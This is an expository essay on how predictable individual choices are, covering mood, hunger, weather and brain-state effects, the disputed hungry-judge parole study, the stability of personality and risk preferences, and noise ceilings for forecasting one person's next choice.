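They are also hard to reconcile with the previous experiment, in which people who were worse at finding a given pair of numbers on the graph were not noticeably less consistent. With at most 33 participants, that test could have missed a moderate association. The tasks also differed. Kurtz-David and colleagues gave people up to 12 seconds to study a graph that stayed on the screen. Misjudging amounts probably matters most when people see the amounts briefly and have to remember them. It is unlikely to explain why Marta switches between two free drinks.

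### Forecasting a choice from a brain scan

*Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state* points out that to predict a particular choice, researchers have to replace some of the randomness in their models with a measurable cause. The midbrain experiment identified a candidate cause, but measuring it barely improves the prediction.

People gambled more than half the time in both states. A forecaster who knew only these averages would predict "gamble" every time, with or without the scan, and would be right 57.9 per cent of the time. The scan could change the forecast only for offers very close to the indifference point. If someone gambles on such an offer 51.7 per cent of the time in the low state and 48.3 per cent in the high state, knowing the state raises accuracy from 50 to 51.7 per cent.

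The effect also explains little of the inconsistency in people's choices. If the midbrain's state varied at random between high and low, two answers to the same question would differ 48.75 per cent of the time, based on the average frequencies and the formula 2p(1 − p). If the state were the same both times, they would still differ 48.69 per cent of the time. These figures come from unusually high and low activity, so ordinary fluctuations would presumably matter less.

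The offers themselves were far more informative. Participants took the least attractive gambles less than 20 per cent of the time and the most attractive ones more than 80 per cent. In the experiment with coins, the difference between precise and imprecise brain signals was 1.8 percentage points, whereas raising the stakes moved the average by about 21 points when the gamble came first. The stakes are also visible on the screen, whereas the parietal signal was a poor guide even to the number of coins a participant had just seen, with a correlation of only about 0.17 between the decoded and actual numbers.

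Better instruments would help somewhat. Chew and colleagues expect direct electrical recordings to reveal a larger effect than functional MRI, whose measurements are noisy. But they would be surprised if the brain's state when an offer appears had a large effect, given how many other things influence a risky decision. The computer in their experiment used only the last few seconds of activity, so a forecaster would have to measure Marta's brain just before she reached for the tin and make the prediction quickly.

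## Moods, hunger and weather outside the laboratory

Weather, mood and hunger all measurably affect what people choose, by amounts ranging from about half a per cent for lottery tickets to about twenty percentage points for snacks. Marta's flatmate has no brain scanner, but can check the weather before guessing what she will drink, or ask how she feels and when she last ate.

### Lottery tickets after an unexpected win

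*Unexpected but Incidental Positive Outcomes Predict Real-World Gambling* (Otto, Fleming and Glimcher, 2016) compared daily lottery sales in New York City with local sports results and sunshine. New Yorkers spent more than $1.3 billion a year on the games in the study. The games had fixed odds and prizes, so a ticket was worth the same every day. The researchers developed their hypotheses on 2011 sales and tested them on 2012 sales, after adjusting for weekdays, holidays, paydays and storms.

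They expected surprises to matter more than results. For each team, they kept a running estimate p of its chance of winning, and updated it after every game:

new p = p + 0.1 × (result − p),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The difference in brackets is called the prediction error. If a team with a 30 per cent chance wins, the error is +0.7 and p rises to 0.37. If a team with an 80 per cent chance wins, the error is only +0.2. The researchers added up the errors of all the local teams that had played and compared the total with the next day's sales. They measured unexpected sunshine in the same way, but compared it with sales on the same day.

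Sales rose by about 0.3 per cent for a typical pleasant surprise in sport (one standard deviation) and 0.35 per cent for one in the weather. Large surprises moved them by up to 0.5 per cent in either direction, in rich and poor neighbourhoods alike. Otto and colleagues also say that people spend about $160,000 more on a day when several teams unexpectedly win. This figure is hard to reconcile with their others, because 0.5 per cent of average daily sales is only about $18,000.

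Surprises for teams in other cities did not have this effect, which makes a coincidence less likely. The amount of sunshine did not predict sales by itself either. This is evidence against the idea that people simply pass more shops in good weather, although they may be especially keen to go out on the first fine day after a dull week.

The sales figures do not show whose behaviour changed. A rise of half a per cent could mean that every buyer became slightly more likely to buy a ticket, or that a few devoted fans bought many more. If a man buys a ticket on one day in five and the effect is the same for everyone, a large surprise raises his chance of buying one from 20 to 20.1 per cent.

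Otto and colleagues did not measure anyone's mood either. They point out that surprises might affect gambling through dopamine without changing how people feel, or might lead people to think other unlikely events are possible too. *Real-world unexpected outcomes predict city-level mood states and risk-taking behavior* describes a follow-up that inferred moods from Twitter posts in 27 counties and used lottery sales from Chicago as well as New York. Surprises predicted both mood and risk-taking, but they could still make people gamble for some reason other than mood.

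### How outcomes add up to a mood

Experimenters can change people's moods and measure them. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018), in *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, alternated quiz questions with an unrelated choice. After each question, participants saw a smiling face and heard a bell, or saw a grimace and heard a buzzer. They then decided whether to accept a challenge to squeeze a handgrip with just the right force. If they accepted, they could win or lose a few euros, and if they declined, they still had to squeeze, but only for 50 cents. The researchers made some runs of questions easier and marked some wrong answers as correct, so participants had good and bad spells without knowing why.

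The participants' mood ratings followed a fading sum of the feedback. A simplified version of the model is

mood now = 0.77 × mood before + latest feedback,

with feedback of +1 for a bell and −1 for a buzzer. Starting from zero, five bells in a row raise mood to 3.17. A buzzer then lowers it to 1.44, so the person is still in a good mood just after getting a question wrong. In the full model, good and bad feedback have different weights, and people in a good mood also take feedback as better than it is.

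Participants who felt better accepted more challenges than expected from the stakes and difficulty. In a second group, the researchers estimated mood from brain scans, because asking about it could influence choices. Acceptance differed by only about 4 per cent between the lowest and highest moods over all choices, but by about 15 per cent when the offer did not strongly favour either answer. People in a better mood gave less weight to possible losses and probably more to possible gains. *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state* reports the same pattern from electrodes inside the brains of 30 people.

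Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues (2023) used a similar quiz in *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions*, testing 102 people twice, about two weeks apart. Participants chose between a small sum with no drawback and €30 with one. The drawback could be a risk of losing €10 instead, a wait of several months, several flights of stairs to climb or pages of foreign text to copy out. A computer kept adjusting the offers towards each person's indifference point.

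People took the €30 option 5.1 percentage points more often during good spells than during bad ones. The difference was 5.2 points in the first session and 5.1 in the second, so the average effect is repeatable. These figures may underestimate the effect, because whenever someone began to favour the €30 option, the computer made the alternative more attractive. The quiz moved people's moods by only about 0.4 standard deviations, and a job offer or a quarrel might move them much more.

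According to Heerema and colleagues, carrying a mood from one activity into another can be useful. If a forager finds ripe fruit on one tree in spring, other trees probably have fruit too, and a good mood encourages her to keep looking. In the experiment, however, doing well in the quiz had no bearing on whether a wait or a climb was worth €30. The mood still affected the choice, so this is a clear case of a whim with a known cause.

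But the moods in these experiments lasted minutes at most. Vinckier and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary moods last hours or days, but they use the lottery results to argue that a similar model could apply to these longer moods.

### Hunger today and snacks next week

Hunger has a much larger effect on food choices. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam free snacks, to be delivered a week later at a stated time. The employees chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps. Half of them chose just after lunch, when most people are full, and half in the late afternoon, when most are hungry. Deliveries were split between the same two times of day, which gave four groups of 50. When the snacks arrived, the researchers pretended not to know what anyone had ordered and let everyone choose again. The table's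 figures for the second choice are calculated from the percentages who changed their minds.

| When ordering | At delivery | Ordered an unhealthy snack, out of 50 | Took one on the day, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 39 | about 46 |
| Full | Hungry | 27 | about 44 |
| Hungry | Full | 22 | about 41 |
| Full | Full | 13 | about 35 |

People took their future hunger into account, since they ordered more unhealthy snacks for the late afternoon than for after lunch. Their hunger when they ordered also mattered, even though it would be gone long before the snack arrived. Of the 100 people who ordered when hungry, 61 asked for an unhealthy snack, compared with 40 of the 100 who ordered when full.

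Economists call this projection bias. People know that their tastes will change, but they underestimate by how much, and so expect to want in future something too close to what they want now. A simple formula for it is

expected value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state.

The value of α ranges from 0, for someone who predicts her future tastes correctly, to 1, for someone who assumes she will always feel as she does now. Present hunger changed the orders by 21 points and future hunger by 31, which corresponds to an α of roughly 0.4. Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day rather than measuring it, so late-afternoon tiredness may explain part of the difference.

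Projection bias does not explain the last column of the table. About 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had chosen independently and with the same probabilities both times, about as many would have switched in each direction. The switching was also common among people who were full both times, so a change in hunger cannot have been the main cause.

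Read and van Leeuwen explain this switch from healthy to unhealthy snacks by the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 100 at once and 100 later, an apple is worth 25 at once and 200 later, and Marta counts everything in the future at half its value. When she can eat straight away, the bar is worth 100 + 50 = 150 and the apple 25 + 100 = 125. A week ahead, she halves all four values, so the bar is worth 100 and the apple 112.5. She therefore orders the apple in advance but takes the bar when the time comes to eat. This may feel to Marta like a sudden whim for chocolate, but anyone who knew these numbers could have predicted it a week earlier.

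### Coats, convertibles and swimming pools

Projection bias can lead people to make expensive purchases on a passing wish. Suppose a warm coat costs £85 and is worth £70 to Marta in a typical winter. On a freezing day it feels worth £120. With an α of 0.4, she expects it to be worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 120 = £90, so she orders it. It arrives on a mild day, when it feels worth only £40. She then expects it to be worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = £58, so she sends it back.

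Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for this pattern in mail orders of cold-weather items. They estimate that if the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the probability of a return increases by 3.95 per cent. Returns are better evidence than orders because a cold day may remind people that they need a coat, and those people would keep it. The effect is small, at most about four more returns for every hundred items.

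*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 40 million vehicle transactions. NBER's *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, a 2012 summary of an earlier version, reports that people were more likely to buy a convertible when it was warm or sunny, and a four-wheel drive after a snowstorm. According to LA Weekly's *This weather making you want to … shop?*, a 20-degree rise in temperature could increase sales of convertibles by more than 8 per cent and reduce sales of black vehicles by 2.1 per cent. *Weather matters when buying a home or car* (2012) reports that clear skies reduced sales of black vehicles by 5.6 per cent compared with overcast skies, and that a swimming pool added $1,600 more to a house's sale price in summer than in winter.

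Sales figures alone do not show that these buyers made a mistake. A warm day is the best time to try out a convertible, and someone who decided in March to buy one may wait for good weather to visit the dealer. Busse and colleagues also mention psychological explanations other than projection bias, such as that sunshine may draw a buyer's attention to the folding roof. Most car buyers do not want a convertible in any weather. If two in a hundred would normally buy one, an 8 per cent rise means 2.16 in a hundred, and the best guess is still that any given customer will buy something else.

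### The parole judges

The best-known and most disputed claim about hunger and decisions comes from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, a study of rulings by Israeli parole judges. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight experienced judges on 50 days (Columbia Business School, *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking*, 2011). Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after the break.

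This pattern is evidence about hunger or tiredness only if the cases just before a break were as strong as those just after it. In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) examined another 227 decisions and interviewed lawyers, a parole judge, and prison and court staff. They found that the order of cases was not random, and concluded that several other factors contributed to the decline in approvals. For example, if prisoners with weaker cases tend to come last, approvals will fall during each session however the judge feels.

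Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso replied that new analyses still pointed to an influence of legally irrelevant factors. This is weaker than claiming that hunger swayed the judges, since many other factors are also legally irrelevant.

The length of cases could also produce the pattern. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the original study overestimated the effect. As Collins explains in *The “effect is too large” heuristic*, the simulated judges take longer over favourable rulings and stop for a break if the next case seems too long for the time left. If six minutes remain, for example, a judge has time for an unfavourable ruling that takes five minutes but not a favourable one that takes seven, so the last ruling before the break is unfavourable and the first one after it may well be favourable. The simulation produced a decline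 in favourable rulings about as large as the real one, although hunger had no effect on the simulated judges.

*Impossibly hungry judges*, an article in Nautilus, argues that the effect is too large to have a psychological cause. Size alone can't prove that, but comparison with other studies lends it support. In the two quiz experiments, mood shifted choices by about 5 and 15 points when people had no strong preference between the options. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* suggests that irrelevant factors also sway judges more when their preferences about a case are weak. But hunger could cut approvals almost to zero only if it made judges refuse even prisoners with strong cases.

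Research on blood sugar gives another reason for doubt. According to *Glucose effects on decisions under risk* (2020), low blood glucose seems to make people prioritise food more and other things less. That fits the snack orders in Amsterdam, but it does not obviously explain why a hungry judge would refuse parole.

Writers on artificial intelligence in law often cite the hungry judge effect as a reason to use automated decision aids. Chatziathanasiou (2022) argues in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that the effect's validity is doubtful. Hunger or tiredness may still have a smaller effect, and courts could test for one by hearing cases in random order.

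### Forecasting one choice from a passing state

A state that reliably changes the average may still be of little use for predicting what one person will do. The table, calculated from the results above, shows how often a forecaster would be right with and without knowing someone's state. The figures for the two mood studies assume that people choose each option half the time on average. The hunger figures slightly overstate the forecaster's accuracy because they use the same 200 people to find the pattern and to test it.

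| Choice | State | Right without knowing the state | Right knowing the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30 with a drawback, or less without one (Heerema and colleagues) | Good or bad spell in a quiz | 50.0% | 52.6% |
| Whether to accept a handgrip challenge, close calls only (Vinckier and colleagues) | Highest or lowest mood | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| Snack for next week (Read and van Leeuwen) | Hungry or full when choosing | 50.5% | 60.5% |
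| Snack to eat now (Read and van Leeuwen) | Hungry or full when choosing | 83.0% | 83.0% |

Knowing whether someone is hungry helps predict which snack they will choose for next week, because hunger changes which choice is more common. It doesn't help predict today's choice, since most people take the unhealthy snack whether they are hungry or full. Because each employee ordered only once, the hunger figures compare different people and don't show how much one person's orders would vary with her appetite. Wanting food more when hungry may not be a whim if a person's utility function takes her bodily state into account.

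Mood explains very little of the inconsistency between repeated choices. If someone chooses the €30 option 52.55 per cent of the time in a good mood and 47.45 per cent in a bad one, and the two moods are equally common, her answers will differ 50 per cent of the time when she is asked twice. If her mood is the same both times, they will still differ 49.9 per cent of the time. Some people may be much more sensitive to mood than average. In Heerema and colleagues' experiment, people whose willingness to wait depended more on mood also tended to be more affected by mood in their willingness to make an effort.

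To find out whether Marta is one of them, her flatmate would have to record her mood and her drink every morning. If mood changes her probability of choosing tea over coffee by 5.1 percentage points, and she is in a good mood on half her mornings, he would need about 3,000 mornings of records, or more than eight years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level.

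## Personality and the stability of preferences over years

Much of human behaviour varies widely from hour to hour around an average that changes slowly. Marta's flatmate, for example, can tell almost nothing about her next drink from her mood that morning, but knowing that she had tea on thirteen of twenty mornings, he can roughly estimate how often she will have it over the next hundred. Psychologists call a tendency that lasts for years a trait, and a passing condition such as hunger or a bad mood a state.

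### A steady average of unsteady behaviour

In 2001 the psychologist William Fleeson proposed describing a person's trait by a distribution showing how often they act at each level of that trait. He used experience sampling, in which people report on themselves repeatedly during daily life. In later studies by Fleeson and Gallagher, participants rated how well adjectives described their behaviour in the previous half hour. *How Stable, Really?*, an article on fluctuations in personality and emotion, summarises the results. Individuals varied more over time than they differed from one another, especially in extraversion and conscientiousness. But people who scored higher on a trait in an ordinary questionnaire showed more of it in their behaviour overall.

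Suppose Marta and Ben rate their talkativeness from 1 to 7 many times. Marta averages 4.5 and Ben 3.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1.5. If their ratings follow bell curves, Marta is more talkative than Ben at 68 per cent of moments, so somebody who met them once would often misjudge which of them is usually more talkative. If the same person averaged 25 separate moments for each, Marta would have the higher average 99 per cent of the time.

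Self-ratings may exaggerate these swings, because adjectives also cover thoughts and feelings, which may change more easily than visible behaviour. A distribution also doesn't explain why Marta is quiet on one occasion and not on another. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) therefore keeps the distribution as the description of a trait and adds an explanatory part, which covers how people react differently to different situations.

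### From single acts to averages

In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published daily records of 51 boys at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at table. Across 21 situations, the average correlation between the boys' behaviour in one situation and another was only about 0.14, although Newcomb had expected some boys to be extraverted everywhere and others nowhere. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes later research that also found low correlations between situations. The usual remedy, which Seymour Epstein discussed in 1979, is to average each person's behaviour over many occasions before comparing people.

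The effect of averaging follows from the Spearman-Brown formula, which is about a century old. If single acts correlate at r, then averages of k acts correlate at

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

If single acts correlate at 0.15, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of 3.75/4.6, or about 0.82, between averages of 25 acts. A correlation of 0.15 means that lasting differences between people account for 15 per cent of the variation in single acts, and everything else accounts for 85 per cent. Averaging 25 acts leaves the 15 unchanged but divides the 85 by 25, which gives 3.4. Lasting differences then account for 15 parts in 18.4, or 82 per cent of the variation in the averages.

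A long record is much less useful for predicting the next act, as the table shows for the same r of 0.15.

| Past acts averaged | Correlation with the average of equally many new acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The last column can't rise above √0.15, or 0.39, however long the record. *How Stable, Really?* reports that questionnaire scores predicted behaviour at randomly chosen moments well, which is more encouraging for forecasters than Newcomb's data. But in those studies, people's reports varied more around their own averages than the averages varied between people, so even knowing everyone's average exactly would have explained less than half of the variation in single reports.

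The formula assumes that the deviations are independent. If Marta has a cold all week, 25 reports from that week give less information than 25 from different months. Shryock, Condon and Weston, in *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, note that it is unclear how far a person's average emotion in a given period, or the variation around that average, reflects a lasting difference between people rather than a passing state.

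### What averaging removes

Mischel and Shoda object that averaging treats all variation around a person's mean as error. They compare it to studying only the climate, where we would learn that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but not what causes the weather to change. They looked for a pattern in the variation, of the form "if A happens, she does X, but if B happens, she does Y".

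Their evidence came from another summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, an average of 167 hours per child. The observers recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them time out. The researchers compared each child's behaviour with the average for that situation, to remove differences common to everyone, such as children being more aggressive when teased than when praised. They then split each child's encounters into two sets and compared the child's pattern of behaviour across the situations in one set with the pattern in the other.

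Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than other children when an adult gave a warning, but less so than others when a child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, when another child was friendly, and not particularly aggressive after a warning. A single aggressiveness score for each child would not show this difference.

If the remaining variation were only noise, the correlation between a child's two profiles would average zero. It averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. Profiles of verbal aggression were just as stable (0.48) when the researchers compared only the three unpleasant situations, so the stability did not come only from differences in how children reacted to pleasant and unpleasant events. These moderate correlations show that some apparently erratic behaviour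 follows a pattern particular to the child. They don't show that the pattern lasts for years, because both sets of encounters came from the same summer.

When people call themselves consistent, they may mean that their behaviour varies between situations in a stable pattern. Researchers observed the conscientiousness of 63 college students around campus. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent from one situation to another than the rest. But their if-then profiles, which describe how a person's behaviour varies by situation, had an average stability of nearly 0.5, while the other students' profiles had almost none.

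Smartphones now provide longer records of behaviour than observers at a camp could collect. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* used 28,692 days of smartphone data from 780 people. After training on six days of each person's behaviour, a machine-learning model tried to identify people from a day's phone use. It succeeded 35.8 per cent of the time using how often they opened each app and 38.5 per cent using how long they spent on each, compared with about 0.13 per cent for guessing. A day of phone use is therefore highly distinctive, but recognising someone from it is a different task from predicting which app they will open next.

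### Appetite for risk over the years

Long-running surveys contain a great deal of evidence about one preference, the willingness to take risks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 579,114 respondents from 33 survey panels and compared 358 measures of three kinds. Some measures ask people how willing they are to take risks, in general or in an area such as health. Others ask how often people do something risky, such as how many times they drank alcohol in the past week. The third kind are behavioural tasks, in which people choose between lotteries or play a game that can reward risk-taking.

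The main statistic is the test-retest correlation, which shows how well a measure preserves people's ranking when they take it again. Bagaïni and colleagues calculated 74,264 of these, over intervals of up to 20 years, and fitted the formula

correlation after t years = rel × (1 + change × (stab^t − 1)).

Here *rel* is reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. *Change* is the share of those reliable differences that depends on factors that can change, and *stab* is how much of those factors' influence remains from one year to the next. The correlation starts at *rel* and falls towards a minimum of *rel* × (1 − *change*).

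| Kind of measure | Reliability (95% interval) | Average correlation between measures of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky activities | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.20 |

The average for reported frequencies covers a wide range, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behaviour. Smokers presumably keep their place in the ranking partly because of addiction, and Bagaïni and colleagues caution that frequency measures also reflect opportunity, since only people with access to a car can drive dangerously. Self-ratings varied less, from 0.52 for risks at work to 0.66 for recreation. Measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than single questions, as expected from the aggregation formula.

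Correlations fell substantially as the interval grew, most clearly for self-ratings and reported frequencies, which started higher. Self-ratings, drinking, smoking and drug use were most stable in middle age and less stable among the young and the old. The stability of results on behavioural tasks had no noticeable relation to age. Men and women were about equally stable on all three kinds of measure.

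Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, had earlier put the five-year correlation at about 0.5 for self-ratings and 0.2 for choices between lotteries. If scores follow bell curves, whichever of two randomly chosen people scores higher on risk-taking will still score higher five years later 67 per cent of the time on self-ratings, but only 56 per cent of the time on lotteries, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation for self-ratings seemed to fall little between five and ten years, and self-ratings were only slightly less stable than major personality traits such as extraversion, whose ten-year correlations are about 0.6.

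A correlation can be high even when everyone changes. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. Mata and colleagues report that people rate themselves as less willing to take risks as they age. They make the same point about intelligence, which has one of the most stable rankings in psychology even though a sleepless night can reduce anyone's performance.

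### Measures that disagree

Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the 358 risk measures. If the measures all captured one underlying appetite for risk, people who scored high on one would usually score high on the others. Correlations between different kinds of measure were even lower: 0.15 between behavioural tasks and self-ratings, 0.06 between self-ratings and reported frequencies, and 0.02 between behavioural tasks and reported frequencies.

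Many of these comparisons pair measures from different areas of life, such as a lottery task and a question about smoking. Measures agreed better when they matched in area as well as kind. But Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, found a similar gap when 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin each completed 39 different measures on one day. The average correlation was 0.20 between self-ratings, 0.08 between behavioural tasks, and 0.06 between tasks and self-ratings. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages looked almost like those from randomly assigned ranks.

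They nevertheless extracted a general factor, R, which summarises what the measures have in common. Their model accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in scores, and R alone for about 19 per cent. R reflected self-ratings and reported activities such as smoking, but hardly any of the behavioural tasks. When 109 participants repeated the whole battery six months later, their two sets of R scores had a correlation of 0.85. The average correlations for single measures were 0.68 for self-ratings, 0.65 for reported frequencies and 0.46 for tasks.

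The general factor is good evidence that people differ in something lasting that they can report about themselves, but it gives little support to the common practice of estimating a person's risk aversion from one set of lotteries and using it to explain how they live.

### Unstable preferences or noisy tasks?

Lottery tasks may show low stability because a few choices between gambles are a poor measure of lasting preferences about risk. People change many of their answers to hard gambles even within one session, so some instability over years is inevitable. An economist who trusts choices more than words might instead conclude that people have no lasting preferences about risk.

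The survey data suggest that tasks are less stable than self-ratings mainly because they are noisier. Bagaïni and colleagues found that the three kinds of measure changed in similar ways over time and differed mostly in reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that in both tasks and self-ratings a quarter of the reliable variance is open to change, and that this part correlates at 0.8 from one year to the next. If self-ratings have a reliability of 0.61 and tasks 0.25, their five-year correlations are 0.51 and 0.21. These are very close to the figures from Mata and colleagues, even though the underlying preference changes at the same rate in both cases.

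Self-ratings also benefit from something like Epstein's averaging. When Marta rates her willingness to take risks, she can draw on many remembered episodes, whereas a task records a handful of choices on one afternoon. If task errors were independent across occasions, the average of about five tasks, each with a reliability of 0.25, would be as reliable as one self-rating.

But "noise" in this model includes short-lived preferences as well as errors. Anything that varies faster than the interval between tests lowers reliability, so a wish to gamble that lasted a day would count as noise even if Marta truly had it. Researchers who survey people a year apart therefore cannot distinguish a mistaken answer from a whim.

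The results from Basel and Berlin also count against the idea that independent errors explain everything. One of the more specific factors in Frey and colleagues' model combined several lottery tasks. Combining them should have cancelled out much of the error, but the factor was not substantially more stable over six months than the individual tasks. Frey and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a state rather than a trait. This conclusion is tentative because the retest included only 109 people.

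Noise cannot explain why the measures disagree either. Unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly, so the standard correction divides their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For tasks and self-ratings, this gives 0.15/√(0.25 × 0.61), or about 0.38. For tasks and reported frequencies, it gives 0.05. The correction is rough when reliability is so low, but even generous estimates are far below 1. Frey and colleagues found that the gap remained after a similar correction, and in the larger dataset reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the differences in how well measures agreed.

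Tasks therefore seem to measure something partly different from what people mean when they call themselves risk-takers. A game with small sums and strict rules may give people little chance to show the tendencies that lead them to climb mountains or change careers. Frey and colleagues also suggest that people may form their preferences during each task, in response to how it presents the options.

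Self-ratings can be stable because a person keeps the same flattering picture of herself for decades. Frey and colleagues respond to this concern with evidence on impulsivity, a related trait. People's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, whereas behavioural tasks correlated with those descriptions at only about 0.1. This makes it unlikely that self-ratings are mere self-deception. However, Bagaïni and colleagues say that few studies have tested how well measures of risk preference predict what people later do.

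### People who vary more than others

In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, people with higher cognitive ability tended to choose more consistently, so some people may be less consistent than others in every task. Such differences can distort measures of taste, and two tasks can even rank people with identical preferences in opposite orders. Suppose Anna and Ben both prefer a certain sum to a gamble in each of ten questions, but Anna picks the gamble once by mistake and Ben three times. Ben looks keener on risk. If both prefer the gamble in ten other questions and each makes mistakes as often as before, Anna gambles nine times and Ben seven, so Ben now looks more cautious.

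Deliberate variation also differs between people. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, in *Stable Randomization*, gave 84 people at Ohio State University sets of twenty identical choices on one screen, knowing that the experimenters would pay for at most one of the twenty. There were four types of problem:

- choices between two bets, one of which was plainly better, such as an 80 per cent chance of $25 (and otherwise $5) against a 20 per cent chance;
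- choices between a gamble and a certain $15;
- games against past players whose overall pattern of choices was known;
- games against other people in the room.

A person counted as a mixer on a problem if she gave the same answer fewer than 18 times out of 20. She counted as a mixer on a type of problem if she mixed on at least one problem of that type.

About 70 per cent of people mixed in each of the four types. If mixing in one type were unrelated to mixing in the others, about 24 per cent of people would have mixed in all four and 1 per cent in none. The actual figures were 52 and 17 per cent. Mixing was therefore a personal tendency that carried over from bets to games.

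Mixing wasn't always sensible. When one bet was better, choosing it all twenty times gave the best chance of winning $25. People who mixed on those questions had expected earnings of $17.14, compared with $18.35 for those who didn't. Mixing was about as common when a single draw decided all twenty choices, so it didn't depend on a belief that different bets would win on different draws. People also kept mixing in an online version that instructed them to give the same answer every time.

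Asking for the choices one at a time reduced mixing on questions with a plainly better bet. When 93 other people learned after each choice whether it was the one that counted, 41 per cent mixed on these questions, compared with 64 per cent in the original experiment. The share stayed low (45 per cent) when they went back to making all twenty choices at once. Mixing between the gamble and the certain $15 did not fall significantly. So for some people, choosing the worse bet was a mistake they could unlearn, while varying between a safe and a risky option looks more like something they wanted to do.

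Agranov and colleagues use "stable" in their title to mean consistent across different problems within one session of about 90 minutes. They did not retest anyone months later, so it is unknown whether people who mix their choices at 20 still do so at 40. They suggest that mixing may help explain why people's risk aversion seems to differ from one task to another.

Knowing that someone is a mixer helps to predict how often she will choose each option, but not the order of her choices. When the better bet had an 80 per cent chance of winning, mixers chose it an average of 15.5 times out of 20, and when its chance was 55 per cent, they chose it 11.6 times. A forecaster who knows only these averages does best by predicting that a mixer will choose the better bet every time, which would be right about 78 per cent of the time on the first question and 58 per cent on the second. If someone doesn't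 mix, a forecaster who has identified her usual answer will be right at least 90 per cent of the time.

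## How accurately individual choices can be predicted

Suppose Ben has tea on 70 per cent of days and coffee on the rest, and each day's choice is independent of the others. A forecaster who knows this does best by predicting tea every day, and she will be right 70 per cent of the time. That is her noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor with the same information could reach, because Ben's choice varies even when that information doesn't.

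### Why agreement with oneself is not the ceiling

Researchers can't observe Ben's 70 per cent directly, so they usually ask people the same question twice and count how often the answers agree. Ben's choices differ on 42 per cent of pairs of days, by the formula 2p(1 − p), and match on only 58 per cent.

Some studies divide a model's accuracy by this kind of agreement. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the method, in which a score of 1 means that the model matches a person's answers as often as the person does when asked again two weeks later. The forecaster who predicts tea every day scores 0.70/0.58, or 1.21. She scores above 1 because Ben's own earlier choice is sometimes coffee, which is always the worse guess, not because she knows him better than he knows himself.

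A perfect simulation of Ben would have tea on a random 70 per cent of days and match him 58 per cent of the time, which is a lower score than hers. A researcher who wants simulated people to vary as much as real ones has to accept this loss of accuracy, but someone who only wants to guess Ben's drink will do best by guessing tea every day.

The ceiling also depends on what the forecaster can measure. Suppose Ben sleeps well two nights out of three, and has tea on 90 per cent of days after a good night but only 30 per cent after a bad one. Overall he still has tea on 70 per cent of days. A forecaster who knows how he slept will predict tea after a good night and coffee after a bad one, and will be right ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.7 = 83 per cent of the time. This raises the ceiling by 13 points, even though Ben's behaviour hasn't changed.

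### Shares, usual choices and next choices

A forecaster's accuracy depends even more on what she is trying to predict. Suppose a café has 100 customers who come in every day. Sixty of them choose tea with probability 0.9 and the other forty with probability 0.2, all independently.

- **The population's shares.** The owner should expect 54 + 8 = 62 orders for tea. Individual deviations largely cancel out, so on about 95 per cent of days the number will be within seven of that.
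- **A person's usual choice.** After 20 visits from each customer, the drink that someone has ordered more often is almost certain to be the one they prefer on average.
- **A person's next choice.** If the owner knows everyone's usual drink and predicts it each time, she will be right on 86 per cent of orders. If she doesn't recognise her customers, she can only predict tea, and will be right on 62 per cent.

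A claim that "people's choices are 90 per cent predictable" could refer to any of these. The owner can plan her stock of tea very accurately even if she wrongly predicts what one customer in seven will choose.

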